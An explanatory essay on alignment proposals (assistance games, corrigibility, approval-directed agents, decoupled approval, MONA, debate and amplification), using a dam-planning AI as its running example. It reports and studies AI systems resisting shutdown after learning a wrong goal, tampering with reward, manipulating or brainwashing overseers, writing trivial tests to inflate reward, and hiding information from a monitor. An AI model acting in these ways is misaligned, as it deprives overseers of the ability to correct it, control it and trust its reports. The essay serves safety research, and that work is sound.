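Some defenders of assistance games agree that the machine would eventually stop deferring to people, but don't see this as a problem. They compare the machine to loving parents, who don't obey a toddler who wishes them dead in a rage. If the planner has learned what the residents want, and they vote against its plan because of a misunderstanding, overriding the vote gives them what they want. This is a fair reply if the machine has learned correctly, but accepting it means giving up human control. It also won't satisfy anyone who wants a say for its own sake, unless the planner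 counts having a say among the things people want.

The difficulty arises when a machine learns the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten describes a machine that engineers meant to serve human preferences but that ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to consult people. Once they tell it that the colour is red, it no longer needs them. The example is deliberately absurd, but the post argues that the same reasoning applies to a machine whose final goal differs from ours by 1 percent.

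In reply to the post, Russell said that the machine would, in the end, let people switch it off. He thought the argument was hard to assess without tracing how the machine's beliefs gradually converge from a weak starting point. He also defended having machines learn preferences, arguing that a rule for learning human values is progress over listing them, just as a procedure for finding square roots is progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he maintained that a bad rule produces a machine that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction, and that even a perfect rule, which produces a machine with the right goal, doesn't make it let people switch it off.

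The disagreement is therefore mostly about the learning rule. Engineers hardly need an off switch if they can write a rule by which the machine eventually learns what people want. Without such a rule, uncertainty provides an off switch only while the machine still has something to learn.

### One wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how small a mistake in the rule can be. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) In its example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In one in ten of these machines, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates +54 where it should get −50.

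The faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever the person wants. If she orders it to shut down, it can only interpret the order as a mistake, because it calculates that no sensible person would give that order. The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and loses 2.5 points on average, more than the machine can gain the rest of the time. Observing the person more doesn't help, because the error is in how the machine interprets what it observes.

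Carey's alternative is to hard-code the machine to always stop on command. The person can then order the safe action and press the button if the machine does anything else, which is worth +0.9 on average. This needs only one small piece of software to be correct, whereas the uncertainty approach needs the machine's whole model of human preferences to be free of serious errors. An off switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed, so making it depend on the rest of the system is a poor idea.

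A hard-coded button gives the machine an incentive to avoid situations in which someone can press it. One remedy is to reward the machine for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a machine with no faults will shut itself down immediately. Another is to make the reward equal to whatever the machine would otherwise have earned, so that it has no incentive to prefer either outcome. Trivial considerations then determine whether the button works. It works if avoiding it would slightly reduce the machine's reward, but fails if the machine has some use for the button's parts.

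More recent work tries to avoid this problem by changing the structure of the machine's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command to the assistance game, along with moves that let the machine block or cause its own shutdown. The aim is a machine that stops when told to, does nothing to prevent or provoke the order, and otherwise does its job well. As its title indicates, the paper argues that this requires incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another absolutely. If obeying an order to stop had that status, no volume of water could make up for disobeying it. Engineers would still have to program the ranking correctly, so Carey's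 concern about programming errors remains.

It isn't clear how they would do so with today's methods. Developers train current AI models by rewarding good outputs and adjusting the model little by little, and Astral Codex Ten argues that this process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about human preferences. Russell objected that this applies only to systems based entirely on deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with parts that engineers program directly. The results above are all mathematical and describe machines that calculate correctly from their beliefs. They show what such a machine would have reason to do, but they can't establish that a trained model will reason that way. The games also include only one person. With 500 residents whose collective preferences form a cycle, the planner could learn every individual's preferences perfectly and still not know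 what "the person" wants.

### Making obedience the goal

The machine in an assistance game obeys because an order is evidence of what people want. With Carey's hard-coded button, the machine stops whether or not it calculates that stopping is best. Some researchers would extend this beyond a single command by making following instructions the system's goal.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, calls his version "do what I mean and check". The system tries to do what its user means by an instruction, and asks first if the meaning is unclear or the consequences are large. Learning more about the user would not weaken its obedience. Suppose the residents tell a planner to stop, but it is certain that they would come to love the dam. An assistance-game planner might reasonably carry on, but Herd's would stop.

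Herd considers this goal easier to reach than full alignment with human values. It doesn't require a theory of ethics, only the rough understanding of ordinary speech that language models already have. A system that misunderstands a complicated request may still understand the word "stop", which gives its users a chance to rephrase the request. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer this goal, since customers generally pay for software that does what they ask rather than what is best for humanity.

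Critics doubt that "what I mean" is precise enough to serve as a goal. Suppose an operator, excited at having just switched the system on, tells it to distribute a cure for ageing, and pictures helicopters spraying it over cities. The system could use helicopters, use aeroplanes because they are more efficient, warn the operator that other governments may react rashly, or remind the operator of an earlier resolution to start with something small. People would disagree about which of these the operator "meant", and telling the system to work out what the operator means by "mean" only repeats the problem. A system that settles on the wrong interpretation may also check the wrong things, so its questions won't necessarily expose the mistake.

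Training could also instil a different goal from the one the developers intended. For example, they might reward a system for writing programs in which they can find no security flaws. Once the system becomes better at this than they are, a program with flaws too subtle for them to notice earns the same reward as a program with none. Similarly, a system trained to follow instructions might learn to look obedient to its trainers. Herd concedes that his proposal covers a system that has misunderstood its instructions, and that a system whose training has failed altogether would probably ignore the order to stop as well. This is a reason to have a separate shutdown mechanism, if anyone can build one that a superintelligent system can't avoid.

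Tests may not show which kind of failure has happened. If a model exceeded its authorised scope in a test, for example, the result alone would not show whether it had misread the limits or disregarded them.

A "corrigible" system is one that lets people correct it. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose a system whose only goal would be to keep a designated person, the principal, able to understand, correct and control it. It would obey instructions because giving them is one way the principal controls it. It would stay in working order for the principal's sake, but not resist shutdown, and it would ask for advice before taking any step it couldn't undo.

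Their examples show how this differs from ordinary helpfulness. A system that finds the refrigerator door open should close it and tell the principal, because the principal can always let the food get warm later but can't make spoiled food fresh again. A system told to throw away everything in the pantry should not give the unexpired tins to a food bank. Donating the food might be kinder, but the principal didn't ask for it, and a system that improves on its orders is pursuing some other goal. By this standard, a water planner would ask before flooding a valley. It is less clear what it should do if nobody answered and the reservoirs were about to run dry, since waiting would then be irreversible too.

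Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility might reinforce itself. A roughly corrigible system would want its principal to find and fix its remaining flaws, so its errors would tend to shrink, whereas a system with a slightly wrong fixed goal would protect the error. If this is right, it answers Carey's worry about small mistakes. But it is still a hypothesis, and the paper is a research agenda without results. Potham and Harms propose to test the idea on models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

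The proposal also depends heavily on who the principal is. In another example, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the system refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms classify the refusal as a failure of corrigibility. They want to certify principals, hold them legally responsible, and add technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Those limits would protect other people, but the principal couldn't correct them, so corrigibility would no longer be the system's only target. If the planner were perfectly corrigible and the water minister were its principal, it would flood the valley on the minister's instructions, whether or not the residents consented.

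## Acting only on what people would approve

A system that follows instructions still needs a way to choose what to do when its instructions don't cover a situation. In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which would do whatever its overseer would approve of.

The agent lists the actions it could take next and estimates the rating, say between 0 and 1, that the overseer would give each one after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate and starts again. If the overseer is the water minister, the planner's list might include drilling test holes in the valley, ordering turbines, and asking residents what they think of the dam. It orders the turbines only if it expects the minister, after long thought, to rate that above everything else on the list.

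A chess program built to win plays the strongest move it can find, even if nobody else understands it. An approval-directed chess program would play the move its overseer would think strongest. The overseer's judgement therefore limits the program's play as much as its own ability does, which seems like a drawback.

One advantage of an approval-directed system is that people can correct it more easily. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* (2015) describes a machine that could learn more about its user by taking apart the user's brain. Even a fairly unintelligent approval-directed agent could predict that the user would rate this badly, so it would not do it. Similarly, if the user would rate shutting down above continuing to run, the agent shuts down, even if it believes it could serve the user better by staying on.

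Approval-directed agents also avoid a weakness of assistance games, in which a machine may stop deferring to people once it has learned what they want. An approval-directed agent that knew everything about its overseer would predict her ratings perfectly, so it would do what she would have told it to.

Rating an action is also easier than rating a whole future, which might contain societies very different from ours. Christiano gives the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the agent knows, without finding out where it actually is. But a superintelligent planner could know more than any human overseer could take in.

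The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent can drive over a bridge, which it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, or take a long detour. It expects the overseer to know whether the bridge is sound. If she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a fatal crossing 0, the expected ratings are 0.99 for crossing and 0.999 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour.

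Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage in an agent that acts only on what its overseer would approve than in a system with a wrong goal. An overseer who barely glances at each action would get a sloppy agent but would probably notice, whereas a system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. This argument seems right for careless overseers but is less reassuring if the agent has misled its overseer.

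### Approval now and approval later

An agent that seeks a person's approval could get it by deceiving them. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whose approval it uses to judge its plans, and when. Abram Demski drew this distinction in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), and Steven Byrnes restates it in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026).

Demski starts with a machine that has no overseer. It tries to maximise the number that its scoring program will produce, so its best plan may be to edit the program to produce a huge number. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through electrodes. The remedy is to have the machine score each plan with its current program. Editing the program stores no water, so the current program gives that plan a low score. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading.

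In the hard problem, a person replaces the scoring program. An agent that tries to maximise the approval it will receive would rate a plan to brainwash the overseer very highly, because she would approve of everything afterwards. It would rate the plan very poorly if it judged plans by her current standards instead.

Suppose the residents will vote in June, and in March the planner considers putting the plant's electricity costs on page 90. This is a good plan if the planner is trying to win the vote, but if it judges plans by what the residents would think of them in March, it should drop the idea, because most people would object to a document designed to stop them noticing something. The planner could still try to change their minds with an honest briefing on the drought, which might move just as many votes and which the residents would probably, in March, want to hear.

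This works only if the overseer's present self understands the plan correctly. Christiano concedes that when an agent shows people its proposed actions for rating, it has an incentive to find actions that distort their judgement when read, even if they are never carried out. Some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw. Christiano hopes to keep the overseer more capable than the process that generates the proposals, partly by giving her AI assistants through amplification.

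### An overseer inside the planning

An agent couldn't literally consult its present overseer about every plan, as the diagram suggests. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a powerful AI system might evaluate billions or trillions. No government could hire enough people to rate them. People might also be unable to read the plans, which would be expressed in the system's own internal terms. The agent would therefore have to consult a learned prediction of the overseer's judgment, and Byrnes, following Demski, asks what happens when that prediction is wrong.

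Even rare prediction errors could matter a lot, because the agent looks for the plan with the highest predicted rating. If it compares a million plans and badly overestimates the rating of one, it may well choose that one. The model that approves commands for Claude Code makes such errors on a small scale when it wrongly concludes that a user has consented.

Even a perfect prediction of what the overseer would approve is limited by what she understands. Byrnes imagines a system inventing new nanotechnology that considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is nonsense, but a real superintelligent system's ideas would presumably sound much like it to us. The overseer doesn't know what the phrase means, so she can't judge the plan, and accurately predicting her response wouldn't show whether the plan is any good.

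Approval after the fact has the advantage that people can judge results. If the planner has already built a new kind of desalination filter, the minister can test the water, but if it has to ask first, she must rate chemistry she doesn't follow. She could give a low rating to everything she doesn't understand, which would confine the planner to ideas that people could nearly have had themselves. She could instead trust the planner, but then she would approve bad plans as easily as good ones.

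One reader of Byrnes's post suggests rewarding the system for explanations that the predicted overseer can follow. The system did not start with its strange concepts, so it must have built them from simpler ones, and perhaps it could lead a person through the same steps. This might work for a new filter, but a minister would probably not have the patience to follow an explanation with ten thousand steps.

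### What pride has to do with it

Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like approval-directed agents. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest and would love the approval of Hugh, whom he admires and who also values honesty. Alex could probably get that approval by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as Alex plans the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so he finds the idea unpleasant and is less likely to go through with it.

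Byrnes says that the imagined Hugh does the job of the present overseer. He attributes the pleasure of pride to a drive he calls "Approval Reward", which he believes is an innate part of how the brain learns. If he is right, a general intelligence can care about someone's approval without being led to fake the behaviour that earns it.

The analogy shows that this arrangement is possible, but not that it is dependable. Alex may still deceive Hugh if he has a strong enough reason. Alex's pride also depends on what he believes Hugh values, and he may be wrong about that. A reader raised a similar worry about AI systems, that nothing in the arrangement would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good.

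Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe system, and he told one commenter that he had no plan for alignment. He studies pride as the Wright brothers studied birds, to learn how something works before designing a machine that may look quite different. He also rejects Christiano's proposed method for building approval-directed agents, iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" in the title of Byrnes's post), because he doesn't think it would produce systems powerful enough to matter.

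### Does the committee have to meet?

One side of an online exchange about human feedback argues that an AI system that can predict people's approval doesn't need to ask for it. A committee reviewing the system's proposal is itself a physical system, the argument goes, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict the committee's verdict. If the prediction is accurate, the review adds nothing. It may even make things worse, because an AI can manipulate people more easily than it can manipulate a calculation built into its own decisions.

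The researchers on the other side reply that people are needed to check whether the prediction is accurate. Values also change, so a prediction that was right last year may be wrong now. A system that could predict people perfectly might also learn to deceive them, or behave differently once it was in use. The two sides are closer than they seem, because the researchers were mainly defending human involvement in training, evaluation and monitoring, and did not insist that people approve each decision as it happens.

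The case for predicting the committee's verdicts depends on the predictions being accurate, which people could test by holding some of the meetings. If 300 randomly chosen proposals went to a real committee and every verdict matched the prediction, the predictions would probably be wrong less than about 1 percent of the time. But nearly all of those proposals would concern pipes and pumps, so they would provide little evidence about whether to trust a prediction on flooding a valley, a decision that comes up perhaps once in a generation.

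A planner can try out wordings on a predicted committee until the committee approves one, which also weakens the claim that prediction protects people from manipulation. Prediction is safer only if something other than the planner's own preference determines what the predicted committee reads.

Tamsin Leake's proposal, "question-answer counterfactual intervals", settles almost everything in advance. A system first generates a large file of random text and sends it to a user. It then does nothing until the user, after thinking about the file for a day, sends back an answer. From then on, the system's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else.

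The predicted user can therefore answer questions that nobody asks the real user. The first might be which mathematical function represents human values. The system predicts the answer, then predicts how the user would improve it if given a day, and repeats this until a predicted answer begins with an agreed phrase that means the work is finished. A similar chain could settle each decision about the water supply, so the real user, having spent one day looking at gibberish, might never hear of the dam.

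Because that day is over before the system starts to pursue its goal, the system can't manipulate the user to change the result, except in some exotic cases. It also has no reason to falsify its predictions if the engineers have succeeded in giving it this goal, though that is a lot to assume. Leake and Persson have since expressed the scheme mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

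A chain of predicted days could still go wrong on its own. A strange idea might spread from one day to the next, or a hostile AI might emerge in one of the imagined worlds and write the answer in the user's place. Several predicted users could check one another's work, but that wouldn't help if something had corrupted them all. The scheme also locks in the values the user held on that one day. Leake considers this desirable because it stops the system from altering them, but a user who later changes her mind has no way to tell the system.

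### Asking about a different action

Other researchers have tried to change what a system gains from influencing people by training it differently. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good actions, the system usually acts and then receives a score. If the action also raised the score, for example by putting the person giving it in a better mood, training reinforces the action.

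One solution is to describe each action to a person and get her score before carrying it out, but the system would then have to wait for her every time. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, get much the same protection without the wait. Their system picks two actions independently. It carries out one, a person rates the other, and only that rating shapes the system's later behaviour.

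To see why this helps, suppose a system can either do its job, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next score the system sees. At the start of training, it chooses each action half the time.

| Question put to the supervisor | Average score seen for doing the job | Average score seen for pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| How good was the action the system took? | 1 | 10 |
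| How good would an independently chosen action be? | 6 | 5 |

Pressing the button looks ten times better than doing the job with the usual question. With the independent question, the button still inflates the scores, but by the same average of 5 points for both actions, so doing the job still scores 1 point higher.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds generally under two assumptions. The supervisor's ratings must be accurate, including about long-term consequences, and tampering must raise the score for every possible question by the same amount. They consider the second assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score for questions about those same actions. A leaflet that cheers people up might raise every rating equally, but one that persuades residents to welcome the planner's leaflets would mostly raise the rating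 of leaflets, and the independent question would not cancel out that increase.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where a character collects apples. The character's score is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so the character can tamper with it by pushing the blocks. The two figures for approval training come from different learning algorithms.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
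|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with scores the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval nearly matched the agent that could not tamper with its scores. That agent presumably disturbed the blocks only by accident. The penalty backfired because the agent learned to evade the detector by going back and forth between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent trained to seek only immediate approval had no reason to seek out the blocks, though it did throw them about when they were in its way.

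The ratings in this experiment came not from people but from a network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted scores. Training took roughly 100 million steps, and human supervisors could rate only a tiny fraction of those. They would also have to judge actions that never happen, which is harder than judging visible results. The agent lost little reward in the apple world because its simulated supervisor already knew how to play.

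### A conversation in a sealed room

Another design limits when a system can benefit from affecting the world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe Boxed Myopic AI, a system that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the system receives no reward for the remaining time.

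The system maximizes only its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and the episode's rewards are final before the operator leaves the room. So even if the system found a way to take over the world, doing so would not increase its reward. In some episodes a human mentor chooses what the system prints, and this happens less often as the system has less to learn.

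Cohen and colleagues prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. With suitable settings, it also almost certainly loses any incentive to seek power outside the room. Both results describe behaviour in the limit of unlimited experience, so they don't show when the system becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be safe much sooner, since learning that an open door means no more reward should take far less experience than learning enough about the outside world to make plans there.

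The proofs need the true description of the world to be among the hypotheses that the system considers. They also have to deal with the fact that the operator's reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory. The system might suspect that an operator could be tricked into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changes this number. The design discourages this suspicion by penalising hypotheses that use a lot of memory during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate model of the room and the outside world takes more memory than a model of the room alone. This is plausible, and they offer some indirect evidence for it, but they don't prove it.

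Cohen and colleagues write that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". The operator is in the room because some work, such as a research proposal, needs a person to score it. The protection comes from the room's walls and the timing of the rewards. The system has a strong incentive to convince the operator, but it has an incentive to be correct only if the operator can tell correct work from work that is merely convincing.

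Critics raised this point in the comments on Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an earlier online presentation of the design. Wei Dai objected to calling the system "benign" when it would hack the operator's mind for the maximum reward if it could. Cohen later changed the word in the title to "unambitious", which was what he had formally shown. Another objection was that an operator might describe some symptoms and ask whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the system can be expected to say no, because a yes would make the operator leave and end its rewards. Cohen answered that the design suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving.

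Christiano worried that people who relied on answers that merely looked good would fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that an unambitious system gives people time to experiment. If a proposal proved faulty, a team could return to the room and ask for the best argument against the next one. He also sketched a version in which the operator reads an answer and then makes a prediction, and the system's reward depends on the prediction's accuracy.

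This defence works if a bad answer does limited damage. But the minister might leave the room with a persuasive plan for a dam that later bursts. The system would have been indifferent to whether the dam burst, and the people downstream would have had no chance to experiment. In any case, nobody can build the system as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

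### Short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings

Language models can already use a related method. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines "myopic optimization" with "non-myopic approval". Training rewards the system for each step only on the basis of that step. This alone would produce a system that never prepared for anything, so an overseer adds a rating for how useful she expects the step to be later.

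MONA is meant to prevent plans in which one step sets up an undeserved reward at a later one. Suppose the planner first writes a questionnaire about what residents need and then a proposal, which is scored against the questionnaire. Ordinary training credits the questionnaire with the proposal's score, so the planner learns to write questionnaires that any proposal would satisfy. MONA credits the questionnaire only with the overseer's judgment of it when she reads it. She doesn't have to spot the trick, because the planner gains nothing from setting it up.

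Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, so it received high measured reward for poor programs. When trained with MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote much better programs.

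In a second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its notes where the monitor missed it, and then used it to decide. In a third, a simple agent moving blocks on a grid learned to obstruct a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors. The language models took only two steps in each task, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to a conversation that lasts for weeks.

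Ratings can be fairly noisy and still work, but they must not depend on what happened after the step being rated. When Farquhar and colleagues let the results influence the overseer's approval, the system could learn multi-step tricks again. This rule is uncomfortable for a water minister, who would normally want to judge a planner by its results.

MONA also leaves the system with an incentive to manipulate the overseer's current rating within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove only that the system has no incentive to influence later ratings, and they give flattery as an example of a problem that MONA can't solve. In a conversation, each message that gets a reply is a step. MONA removes the reward for an opening message that makes the minister more receptive to next week's request, but a single message that wins her over immediately is rewarded as much as before. MONA also doesn't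 guarantee that a system won't scheme to pursue a goal it picked up elsewhere in training.

MONA makes a system less useful because the system learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who recognised it as brilliant only afterwards. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have given it a low score. Writing in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose capacity for harm they considered limited. They were developing it for systems far more capable than people, where a plan that people can't understand might be a disaster, or might supply the region with water while leaving the valley alone. A planner trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn the beneficial plan unless the minister could see why it would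 work.

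## Letting AI systems argue or divide the question so that people can judge

A water minister who can't follow an AI planner's reasoning may still be able to judge it with help from a second AI system. This is the strongest reply to the worry that people won't understand what a superintelligent system asks them. The second system would be as capable as the planner, and its developers would reward it for exposing the planner's mistakes. The minister would only have to understand the small point on which the two systems still disagreed at the end, not the whole plan.

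Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be instructed, for example, to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.

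"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not a full comparison of the two places. A system loses if it changes its answer partway through, for example to Hawaii. If both systems argue as well as possible, the judge can take an unanswered objection as a sign that no good reply exists.

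Both systems can give the same answer if they think it is the best one, whereas lawyers must argue for the client they have, so neither system has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that systems trained on many such games will learn to be honest because honest answers win. This depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can settle whether that is true for any given kind of question.

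The two systems also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other couldn't refute. Developers can arrange this by having a system debate a copy of itself. But they can't let both copies win, because the copies might then agree on a lie.

Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly as a way to train systems. Once trained, a system can state its answer without a debate. They also expect developers to train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, because people won't have time to judge every debate. Debate would give people a veto over the dam only if the government held a debate about it and had a person, rather than the model, judge it.

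### A million steps and twenty exchanges

Suppose the planner simulates the reservoir hour by hour for 114 years, which takes about a million steps. It predicts that the reservoir will end up half full, while a rival system predicts that it will end up empty. The minister can't check a million steps, but she can check one by adding the hour's inflow to the water at the start of the hour and subtracting the outflow.

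The planner first has to state the water level at the halfway point. If that figure is wrong, the first half contains a mistake. If it is right but the final figure is wrong, the second half contains a mistake. The rival picks a half, the planner states the level at its midpoint, and they continue. Each exchange halves the part in dispute, so a million hourly steps shrink to fewer than 1,000 after ten exchanges and to a single step after about twenty. The minister checks the arithmetic for that hour and declares a winner.

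A lying planner can't escape this procedure. Both systems agree on how much water there is at the start, so if the final figure is false, some step must lead from a true figure to a false one. The planner can change where the false step falls by choosing different intermediate figures, but it can't remove that step. Because the rival chooses which step to challenge, the planner has to be ready to defend all of them. An honest planner has no false step, so a lying rival ends up disputing an hour in which the arithmetic is correct.

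In a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues found that debate worked much better when the debater arguing for a false answer had to commit to it in advance. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the one arguing for the true digit won 88.9 percent of the time. This fell to 74.4 percent when its opponent didn't have to name a digit beforehand and could change its answer during the game.

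The reservoir example works only because the rival can rerun the simulation and find out which half is wrong. It also assumes that each step has one correct result, which isn't true of weather. A planner that simulates random rainfall could choose a long run of wet hours that are each plausible but together would almost never happen. The minister would find nothing wrong with any single hour. The rival could respond with an equally plausible run of dry hours, but it could do the same to an honest planner. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

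### What the mathematics shows about a weak judge

Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. This judge can settle harder problems when the debaters are allowed to say more.

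| What the judge hears | Problems it can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Those it can solve unaided | P |
| One proposed solution | Those with a solution it can check | NP |
| A proposal and one objection | Those where some proposal survives every objection | Σ₂P |
| A debate of polynomial length | Those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes | PSPACE |

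The last class includes perfect play in the board game Go with a limited number of turns. An amateur can't tell whether a master's move is good, but she can watch two masters play to the end and count the score. So in principle, only the debaters' ability limits what a debate can settle, even when the judge is weak.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake, so it doesn't show that a minister could judge a debate about a dam. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They point out that people have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If the planner opens with a falsehood that the minister has always believed, the rival may not be able to talk her out of it. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or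 choosing people who are good at judging, but admit that people may still not be good enough.

Long technical arguments raise a similar difficulty. A dispute about a proof thousands of pages long might end in disagreement over a single inference, full of terms the judge doesn't know. She could still check that the conclusion follows from the premises, just as she could see that if all glorps are blue and this is a glorp, then it is blue. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

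### Dividing the question among assistants

Amplification gives the minister assistants instead of a pair of opponents. She might split the question of whether to build the dam into these:

- How much water will the region need in 30 years?
- How much rain will the valley collect in a dry decade?
- Can the rock hold the weight of the dam?
- How much would the desalination plant add to a household's bill?
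- How many people would lose their homes, and where would they go?

AI assistants answer these, and she combines the answers. If an assistant can't answer a question directly, the question can be split again. The question about the rock might become questions about each test hole, then about each layer of stone in a hole, until every piece is easy. Developers then train the assistant on the original question and the minister's combined answer. The improved assistant can answer questions of that size without splitting them, so it can help her with larger ones, and the process repeats.

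Irving and colleagues describe amplification and debate as closely related, since both rely on a tree of smaller questions. In amplification, people or assistants have to work through the tree, whereas debaters follow a single branch. Suppose there are 1,000 possible sites for the dam. In a debate, the planner names one and the rival wins by naming a better one. In amplification, somebody has to organise the comparisons into a tree, which has about ten levels if each question compares two groups of sites.

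Amplification also depends on somebody thinking of the right question. If the assistants confirm that the dam would survive a flood and that it would survive an earthquake, but nobody asks about the two together, the minister may approve a dam that would burst if both happened at once. A rival in a debate would have a reason to raise the point. Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the system that writes the sub-questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

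Some questions may not split into parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a difficult task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time. But a geologist with 30 years of experience may distrust a rock face without being able to say why. If her judgment comes from seeing thousands of rock faces, it may not reduce to a short list of facts. The minister then has to either trust the expert or ignore what the expert knows, whether the expert is a person or an AI.

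Dividing the question into sub-questions may also leave out a resident's attachment to the valley. Assistants could correctly price her house, count her neighbours and measure the river, but she might care about how these things fit together, which none of the sub-questions covers.

### The mistake nobody can find

The main technical objection to both methods came from people who had tried one of them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people were both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

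Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the opponent could counter this by questioning a copy of the system saved when it made the statement, since the copy wouldn't know where the debate had gone afterwards. Other debaters made only true statements that together suggested something false, so the researchers let the opponent challenge whether the statements supported the answer. This rule would help against a water planner that tried to win a vote by arranging accurate facts misleadingly, provided that the rival noticed.

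Researchers studying debate couldn't stop what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number. A quick test proves that the number has factors, meaning smaller numbers that divide it exactly, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there are none below a certain point and none above it. At least one of these is false, but an honest debater can't always tell which one to challenge, because anyone who could would be able to find a factor by repeating the process.

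They regard this as a simple example, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. The physics debates worried them more because the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. A debater can build such an argument by repeatedly choosing a relevant claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough such claims, he has either a defensible position or enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

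Suppose the planner argues that the dam is safe using 1,000 claims about the rock, one of which is false. The rival has learned from thousands of other dams to recognise a dangerous one, so it can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but it can't identify the false claim. If the minister checks 20 claims at random, she has a 2 percent chance of finding it. She can't just side with the rival either, because a dishonest rival could make the same objection to a sound argument.

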